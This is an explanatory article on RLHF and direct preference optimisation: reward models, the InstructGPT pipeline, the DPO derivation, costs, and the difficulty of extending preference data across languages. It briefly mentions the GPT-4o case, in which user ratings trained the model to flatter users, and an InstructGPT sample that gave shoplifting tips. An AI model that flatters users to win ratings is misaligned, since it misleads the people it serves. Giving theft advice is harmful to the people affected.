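# RLHF and direct preference optimisation: how preference data shapes language models, what it costs, and why it is hard to extend across languages and cultures

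## How comparisons between answers become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) train a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use them late in training, when the model can already write fluent text, to make its answers more useful, clearer or safer. The judgements, called preference comparisons, come from paid or volunteer annotators who read two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. In many projects another model now does some or all of the judging, but large companies still pay people to do it. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to workers on data platforms, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials for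 the later stages of training.

### From continuing text to answering

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (billions or more) until it predicts the next token well across a vast collection of web pages, books and code. In *Lecture 1* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

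The product is a base model, which continues text. Lambert shows this with a prompt (the text a user supplies) that is an unfinished sentence, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B completed it with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training as an assistant, named Bush in a full sentence, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

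Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for much of that change. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers by raising the probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. They usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the calculation so that the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them. The model being trained is also called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means a rule for assigning probabilities to answers.

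*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes weaknesses of imitation before testing an alternative. The SFT objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, since both depart from the example text. It also trains the policy to imitate every example in the collection, including the bad ones.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

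In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. For some tasks the reward is easy to define. A program that balances a pole on a cart, for example, can earn one point for every step the pole stays up. Nobody has such a formula for a helpful answer or a good poem, and the existing substitutes are poor. Summarisation researchers had long used ROUGE, a score based on the overlap in wording between a summary and a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE scores matched annotators' preferences about 57% of the time when both summaries came from their supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models. On summaries from their better models, which were trained on human feedback, the match fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

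Having people write an ideal answer for every prompt is slow, and for some tasks impossible. Judging answers is easier than writing them. Someone who could not write a good poem can often say which of two poems is better, and people can recognise a backflip without being able to make a simulated robot do one.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players by showing people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. A second neural network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which had no reward formula, from about 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Atari was harder. With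 5,500 human comparisons, the method did well on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons instead of numerical scores because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. Annotators preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time. For an SFT model about ten times as large, the figure was 43%. The result does not show that annotators' time is better spent comparing summaries than writing them, because the team could not afford the fair test, in which annotators would have spent a similar amount of time writing high-quality examples.

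### From choices to scores

Training needs a number for each answer, and annotators supply only choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and relates the scores to choices as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If 75% of annotators prefer A, the odds are three to one and the scores differ by ln 3, about 1.10. If 90% prefer A, the difference is ln 9, about 2.20. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change none of them. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by giving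 the human-written reference summaries an average score of 0.

A reward model is a neural network that learns to produce these scores. Developers typically take a language model, often the one that came out of SFT, and add a final layer that outputs one number for a prompt x and an answer y. For each comparison, with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, the training loss is:

L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

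This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It drops to 0.29 if the chosen answer leads by 1.10 and rises to 1.39 if it trails by 1.10. Minimising the average loss over the dataset raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. The adjustment is largest when the rejected answer scores higher, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's lead grows. The procedure still works when annotators disagree. If three in four choose A, the loss for that pair is lowest when A leads by exactly ln 3, or about 1.10.

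The formula is a rough assumption about people. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert points out that preferences shift over time, depend on how a question is framed and can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), a pattern that no set of single scores can represent. The scores also lose information that matters once annotators come from different places. A gap of 1.10 fits a crowd in which everyone picks A three times in four, but it fits equally well one in which three quarters always want A and one quarter always wants B. In the second crowd, a sizeable minority will reliably get the answer it likes less.

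Reward models also learn biases that are weaker in annotators, such as favouring longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edit shortened the summary, the model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

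RLHF uses the reward model's scores to train the policy, while DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Both keep the policy close to a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model.

### What a preference dataset contains

A typical record contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen answer says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected answer refers vaguely to light and the atmosphere and concludes that it is "basically just physics". Some datasets also include the annotator's reasons, the strength of the preference or the earlier turns of a conversation.

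Annotators can rank answers in order or rate each one by itself, say four out of five. Developers mostly train on rankings. Many collect them on a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The scale may have five points with a tie in the middle, or eight points with no tie, which forces annotators to choose. Most developers then discard the grades and record only which answer the annotator preferred. They can also turn ratings into rankings by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

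A "chosen" answer is one judged better than the alternative shown. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data* that both answers may be wrong and the record can still be useful. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a Reddit post by a bride who fears that she will cry while shopping for a wedding dress. One summary included doubts about trying on dresses that she had not expressed. The other was accurate but missed the main point. Four annotators chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. A dataset that keeps only the majority's choice would label the inaccurate summary "chosen".

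It also matters which model wrote the answers. Comparisons are on-policy when the answers come from the model in training or, in the looser sense common for language models, from a closely related model such as its previous version. A reward model is reliable only for the kind of text annotators have judged, and the language model's text changes as it trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected feedback only at the start of training, their program for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. Stiennon and colleagues worked in rounds, sending annotators new batches that included summaries from their latest models. Lambert considers on-policy data especially important for RLHF but notes that the public evidence for this is thin. If that view is right, comparisons become less useful with each new model, and a team has to keep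 buying new ones.

### Agreement and win rate

Annotators often disagree. In the summarisation project, annotators matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time on a test subset, and the researchers matched one another 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, but much of it comes from close calls. If 75% of people prefer one answer and 25% prefer the other, two annotators picked at random will agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), even if neither makes a mistake. Taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one judgement per pair because it wanted more pairs.

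Raw agreement percentages can mislead, since two people who both nearly always pick the first answer will usually agree, even without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means it is perfect. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for two of its authors, who judged the same 50 pairs for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the pairs for helpfulness (kappa 0.58) and 60% for summaries (kappa 0.21).

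High agreement between annotators is not always the right goal. Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators to match the researchers' idea of a good summary, and dismissed the weakest. They thought this was defensible for summaries but probably wrong for tasks where people disagree about what the model should do. Of the 21 annotators who answered a survey about their backgrounds, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

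To check whether training worked, developers commonly report a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's or to a fixed reference answer. A model's win rate against an equal opponent is 50%. The figure depends on the opponent, the judge (who may be a person or a model), and surface features such as length. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for the greater length of their models' summaries, the rate at which those summaries were preferred to the references fell by about five percentage points.

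### Where the money goes

Four kinds of cost recur, and published totals rarely include all of them. The two early projects already differ enormously in scale.

| Cost | Christiano and colleagues, one Atari game | Stiennon and colleagues, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' time | About 5 hours, roughly $36 at the US minimum wage | Thousands of hours |
| Management and quality control | A task description of one or two sentences | Paid training, a shared chat room, office hours, regular checks against the researchers' own choices |
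| Answers to compare | Clips from the training run itself | Summaries sampled from a series of models |
| Training compute | About a day on one graphics processor (GPU), roughly $25 | About 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model |

Prices per comparison do not all cover the same work. Banerjee and colleagues' estimate for a human comparison includes only annotators' labour, whereas their price for a model-made one includes both writing the answers and judging them. Neither figure includes paying staff to write instructions and check the work, and a team must pay part of that cost again for every language it adds.

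The next ten cases show who or what made the comparisons and how those comparisons changed a model's behaviour. InstructGPT and DPO come first because most later work builds on one or the other. GPT-4o is included as a public failure in which ratings from ordinary users helped to make the model flatter them. Llama 2 and the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues give unusually concrete figures on what comparisons cost and what a budget buys. The other five cases deal with languages other than English and with different ideas of a good answer: hired annotators in 13 languages, translated prompts in 23, tests of reward models across languages and cultures, a collection effort in Basque, and a survey of people in five countries who want different answers to the same prompt.

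## InstructGPT: reinforcement learning from the rankings of about 40 people

In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API, the service software developers use to send prompts to its models. InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a base model from 2020 with up to 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 could do useful work, but people often had to word the prompt so that the answer would be a natural continuation of the text. When researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 continued with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

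In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters in three stages: SFT on example answers, fitting a reward model to annotators' rankings, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. Customers used versions trained on the same human data with a slightly different method, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

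### The annotators and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers' own flags and rankings, and a grade of six out of seven from the researchers for the written replies. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech, because OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire people by demographic category.

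Nineteen annotators answered a voluntary survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair. The News International later reported that contractors who worked on ChatGPT, including one whom Ouyang and colleagues thank by name, earned $15 an hour or more, without benefits. That rate is for work on ChatGPT, not for the InstructGPT rankings.

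When the annotators produced training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A sample that Ouyang and colleagues published shows the effect of the first instruction. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave a paragraph of tips.

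### Stage one: example answers

GPT-3's customers rarely sent plain instructions, so the annotators had to write most of the first prompts. Once an early InstructGPT was running in the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, customers' prompts became the main source. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and filtered out personal information. Nearly half of the prompts in the ranking data asked for some kind of writing, and another quarter were open questions or requests for brainstorming.

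| Stage | Training prompts | From annotators | From customers | What annotators added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Example answers |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers per prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first total overstates the number of different tasks. Annotators sometimes wrote an instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made more than one training prompt from it by choosing different examples each time.

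SFT on this data ran for 16 passes. After the first, the model got worse at predicting example answers it had not seen, which is usually a sign that training should stop. The researchers continued because the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving.

### Stage two: rankings and the reward model

For each prompt in the second set, an annotator saw four to nine answers, most of them from SFT models. The annotator rated each answer from one to seven, answered yes-or-no questions about it (for example, whether it invented facts or gave harmful advice), and then ranked all the answers, with ties allowed.

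A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons. With nine answers, the best beats eight others, the second beats seven, and so on down to one, which makes 36 comparisons. Four answers give six. The 33,207 prompts therefore yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, less the ties, which the researchers dropped. Ranking also saves reading, because an annotator who judged the same 36 pairs separately would have to read 72 answers instead of nine.

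The 36 comparisons are not 36 independent pieces of evidence, however. If an annotator misreads one answer, up to eight comparisons may be wrong. The overlap also caused trouble in training. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, each answer turned up in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once:

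L = −[ 1 / (K(K−1)/2) ] × Σ log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

This is the Bradley–Terry loss from the previous section, averaged over every pair in one ranking. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. Training also takes less computing because the reward model scores each of the nine answers once and reuses the scores for all 36 pairs.

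One reward model with 6 billion parameters was used to train policies of every size. A 175-billion-parameter version could predict people's choices slightly better, but its training was less stable and the next stage would have required far more computation.

Annotators who supplied training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, the researchers split the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the groups in the training data and 69.6% on the group left out. The reward model predicted a choice about as well as another annotator would have, and little of what it had learned was peculiar to individuals. But all five groups had passed the same screening, so the test does not show how well the model would predict the choices of people outside that pool.

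### Stage three: reinforcement learning

The third stage needs prompts but no new human judgements. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, and repeats the following steps:

1. The policy writes an answer to a customer's prompt.
2. The reward model scores the finished answer.
3. The training program subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference model, here the SFT model from which the run began.
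4. Another network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The program uses the gap between prediction and outcome to estimate the token's advantage, which is positive if things went better than expected.
5. The program makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

The 175-billion-parameter policy and its smaller siblings each wrote about 256,000 answers in batches of 512, or roughly eight answers per prompt. The full objective was to maximise:

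E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

E stands for an average. In the first average, x is a customer's prompt, y is an answer written by the policy π, and r is the reward model's score. The logarithm compares the probability that the policy gives the answer with the probability that the reference model π_ref gives it. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β, which OpenAI set to 0.02, sets how heavily a given divergence is penalised. The last term uses ordinary pretraining text z to deal with a side effect described below.

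Suppose the policy writes a 100-token answer and gives every token 1.5 times the probability that the reference model gives it. The logarithm of the probability ratio for the whole answer is 100 × ln 1.5, about 40.5, and the penalty is 0.02 × 40.5, or 0.81. To match an answer with no penalty, this one must score 0.81 higher, which corresponds to a 69% chance that an annotator prefers it.

Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards text that the reward model can't judge reliably, and produce answers that score well but read badly. This was the problem behind the GPT-4o case. Annotators gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 and at 2, where the penalty left too little room to improve. The best values were about 0.01 to 0.02.

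The direction of the divergence also matters. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, the penalty grows without limit if the policy favours text that has almost no probability under the reference model, which rules out many kinds of gibberish. But a policy that drops answers making up half of the reference model's probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, incurs a penalty of only β × ln 2, or 0.014, so the penalty does little to preserve variety.

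PPO has a separate limit on how far the policy can move in one round. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch, and let A be its advantage. For each token PPO maximises:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

The clip function sets any ratio below 0.8 to 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 to 1.2. Once a good token has become 1.2 times as probable as before, raising its probability further does not increase the objective, and neither does lowering a bad token's probability below 0.8 times its earlier value. Clipping limits the change in each update, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the SFT model over the whole run.

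Training requires four models to be available at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) points out that the policy and the value model are also being trained, and that the policy has to generate text throughout. For the largest InstructGPT, two models had 175 billion parameters and two had 6 billion. At two bytes per parameter, they take up about 724 gigabytes, before the extra memory that training requires. Smaller teams often train compact add-on matrices instead of all the parameters. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) omits PPO training of every parameter because of its "extreme cost".

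### What the training changed

Annotators preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, annotators chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still chose it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt that steered it towards following instructions.

These figures combine the effects of SFT and preference training. The 73.4% win rate against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model comes closer to isolating what the rankings added.

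The small model had not become more capable than the large one. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a short passage, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 55% and the largest GPT-3 scored 78%. Annotators rewarded answers that addressed the question in front of them. OpenAI described the training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but users found hard to draw out.

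The choice of prompts and judges could have biased the test in InstructGPT's favour, because the main prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models and many of the judges had produced the training data. The researchers repeated the comparison with prompts sent to GPT-3, and with new annotators who came from the same suppliers but had not taken the screening test, and found that neither change made much difference.

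Other results were mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked for respectful language, but more toxic text when asked for offensive language. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. InstructGPT also hedged; when asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows.

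### What it cost in other abilities and in computing

Training on customers' prompts made the models worse at some standard language tests, a loss the researchers call an "alignment tax". The scores below are for 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
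| DROP (reasoning about numbers in a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the effect of the γ term in the objective. During reinforcement learning, the researchers kept training the policy to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, using eight examples for every answer the policy generated. This recovered most of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above its starting point. It helped little on DROP, where most of the decline was already present after SFT. In the paper, "InstructGPT" normally means the model trained with this term.

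In tests on the smallest model, the researchers raised the KL penalty coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value. This did not fully restore the scores, and the policy's reward fell sharply. Mixing in pretraining text worked better but doubled the training time.

Even so, this training took far less computing than pretraining. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. SFT of the largest model took 4.9, about 0.13% of that amount, and reinforcement learning with pretraining text took 60, or 1.6%. These figures are for single training runs, so they exclude the many trial runs the team made to choose its settings, and they also leave out the annotators' wages.

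### Aligned to whom?

Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the models with a particular set of people. The annotators wrote the examples and ranked the outputs. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied the prompts, and their interests may differ from those of the people who use their products. For example, a company might want users to stay on its platform longer than the users would like. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers to its API from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which skewed the group towards those employees' networks.

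The researchers do not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences. They argue that no single model can match everyone's preferences, and suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups. They also question averaging people's judgements, because those of a minority might deserve more weight when a text particularly affects its members. OpenAI had paid for only one person's judgement on most comparisons, so the dataset offered little help with this weighting.

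The data was also almost entirely in English. An automatic classifier labelled about 96% of roughly 110,000 data points as English, and the researchers think the true share may be 99% or more. The rest included small amounts of at least 20 other languages, including Swahili, Thai and Malayalam. The annotators usually skipped prompts in languages they did not know, but sometimes used a translation service.

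InstructGPT could nevertheless follow some instructions in other languages, such as the French prompt for a story about a frog. This is an early sign of cross-lingual transfer, but the researchers gave only selected examples and did not measure how often it worked. A Swedish version of the same prompt produced a story mostly in English, with the Swedish word for frog, "groda", left in the middle of sentences. A model can also follow an instruction in another language without giving an answer that its speakers would prefer. OpenAI acknowledged that training in English had biased the model towards the cultural values of English-speaking people.

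### How later pipelines differ

InstructGPT showed that rankings from a small team could change a large model's everyday behaviour using a small fraction of its pretraining compute. It gave much weaker evidence about whose preferences the model would satisfy, since even the new annotators came from the same two suppliers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the three stages as the standard pipeline, but notes that companies rarely run them only once. They keep updating the comparisons, prompts and reward models. Companies also began to collect many more human comparisons, as Meta did for Llama 2.

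Researchers outside OpenAI found the method hard to reproduce. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) attributes this to small programming choices that affect stability, the difficulty of judging open-ended answers and long training times. For its own reproduction, the paper went back to the simpler task of summarising Reddit posts, and it documented more than 20 implementation details.

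The balance between stages has changed too. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that used about a million examples for SFT and about a million preference pairs. It then added reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, centred its training on this kind of reinforcement learning and added preference reward models near the end. Some newer recipes train separate specialist models and then teach a single model to imitate them all. A program cannot check an answer's tone or tact in the same way, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip preference training altogether for reasoning and agent work with checkable results.

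Developers who still use a reward model may not need new human rankings to build one. *Rufus-Air* (2026) took prompts from a public preference dataset, ignored the accompanying human choices, and used an existing open reward model to score the policy's new answers. People's judgements still shape such a policy, but indirectly, and the team that trains it may have had no contact with annotators.

PPO now has simpler alternatives. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Lambert adds that many developers of reasoning models have also turned off the KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation needs no separate reward model and doesn't generate answers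 during training.

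## Direct preference optimisation: training on comparisons without a reward model

PPO improves a policy by trial and error, sampling answers and adjusting the policy to the reward model's scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a formula gives the best policy for the same objective directly. One term in the formula is impossible to compute in practice, but it cancels when the formula is used to compare two answers to the same prompt. This leaves a loss that developers can minimise on a fixed set of comparisons, much as they run SFT.

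### The derivation

The starting point is the objective from InstructGPT's third stage, without the pretraining term:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

The denominator resembles a probability, but its values for all possible answers do not add up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z(x), fixes this and defines a new policy, π*:

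Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence of π from π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*.

This policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and shifts them towards answers with higher rewards. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and A's reward is 0.11 higher than B's. With β at 0.1, A's probability grows by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, relative to B's, so the best policy gives A a probability of 75%. With β at 1, the factor is only 1.12 and A's probability is 53%.

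Real prompts have far too many possible answers for anyone to calculate Z(x). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore used the formula in the other direction, solving it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same in each score and cancels:

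P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ( β log( π*(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π*(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) )

The last step replaces π* with the policy in training and takes the negative logarithm, as for a reward model:

L = −log σ( β log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) )

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. That quantity is the policy's implicit reward, which is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution can represent any pattern of preferences that Bradley–Terry scores can, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. They derive a second version of the loss for full rankings, like those InstructGPT's annotators produced. Neither version has a separate KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025)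 notes that the constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model in the loss.

### One update in numbers

When training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the logarithm of their probability ratio is zero for both answers and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training this logarithm is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, a margin of 0.3. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.3), or 57.4%, and the loss has fallen to about 0.554.

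Reaching a prediction of 90% would take a difference of 22 between the two logarithms. Each logarithm is a sum over tokens, so the change per token is small. If both answers have 100 tokens, the difference reaches 22 when each token of the chosen answer becomes about 1.12 times as probable and each token of the rejected answer becomes less probable by the same factor. A lower β requires a larger shift for the same prediction, so it lets the policy move further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

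The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each adjustment, is:

∇L = −β σ( r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c) ) × [ ∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x) ]

Here r̂ is the implicit reward. Training moves against the gradient, so the part in square brackets raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor σ(…) is the probability that the policy assigns to the wrong order. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.43 in the example above. It rises to 0.90 if the rejected answer's implicit reward is 2.2 higher than the chosen answer's, and falls to 0.10 if it is 2.2 lower. A pair that the model orders wrongly by this margin therefore changes it up to nine times as much as a pair that it orders correctly by the same margin.

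The weighting also stops training from lowering the probability of rejected answers indefinitely. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so a method that raises those of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones without this weighting can always lower the rejected ones further. Rafailov and colleagues tried such a method, unlikelihood training, for summarising Reddit posts. Some of the summaries consisted mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times.

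### The original experiments

The first experiment used a known reward instead of human judgements. GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored the continuations for positivity. The team generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gave six pairs per opening and 150,000 comparisons in total. Across 22 training runs, they varied how far each method could move from the reference model, then measured the reward and the KL divergence from that model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with PPO runs trained on the classifier's scores.

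For summaries of Reddit posts, the team trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 judged the results against summaries written by people. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%. At higher temperatures, which make token choice more random, PPO's win rate fell as low as that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which were not part of either model's preference training, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

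The team also asked volunteers to compare summaries from DPO and PPO. They preferred DPO's 58% of the time, in 272 responses, so chance could account for about six percentage points in either direction. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when given a simple prompt, and 54% when the prompt also asked for conciseness. The team used the second prompt for its main results because it came closer to people's choices. Changing the prompt shifted GPT-4's result by seven points, more than the four-point gap between DPO and PPO in the main test.

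The third experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. No SFT model was available, so the team made a reference model by training Pythia to imitate the chosen answers. GPT-4 rated DPO's answers above the chosen answers, and DPO roughly matched a method that needs far more computation because it samples 128 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. The team used that method in place of PPO because they could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the original Pythia. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how DPO compares with a well-trained PPO policy.

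One published example from this experiment shows the limits of GPT-4 as a judge. A user asks for help with an essay on the civil rights movement. The DPO model's answer wrongly describes African Americans as having been "the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States", while the dataset's answer asks what the user wants to write about. GPT-4 chose the DPO model's answer because it was more detailed.

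### What DPO saves

DPO keeps only two of PPO's four models, the policy and the reference model, and trains only the policy. Because the answers never change, a team can calculate the reference model's probabilities once, store them and remove that model from memory. For a policy the size of the largest InstructGPT, at two bytes per parameter, the model weights would then take up 350 gigabytes, compared with about 724 under PPO. Most of that saving depends on storing the probabilities, since InstructGPT's reward and value models were small. DPO also avoids the extra memory needed to train a value model.

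DPO saves time because it does not generate text. A model can process all the tokens of an existing answer in parallel, but must generate a new answer one token at a time. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) gives estimates for small training runs on Nvidia H100 processors: 11 hours on one processor for SFT, 32.6 hours on one for DPO, and about 80 hours on two to four for GRPO. GRPO therefore uses roughly five to ten times as much processor time as DPO.

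DPO does not reduce the need for comparisons. The DPO summarisation model depended on the annotators whom Stiennon and colleagues had trained and paid. In one respect standard DPO needs more from annotators than PPO does, because it can't learn from a prompt without a comparison, whereas InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage needed only prompts.

### Answers outside the dataset

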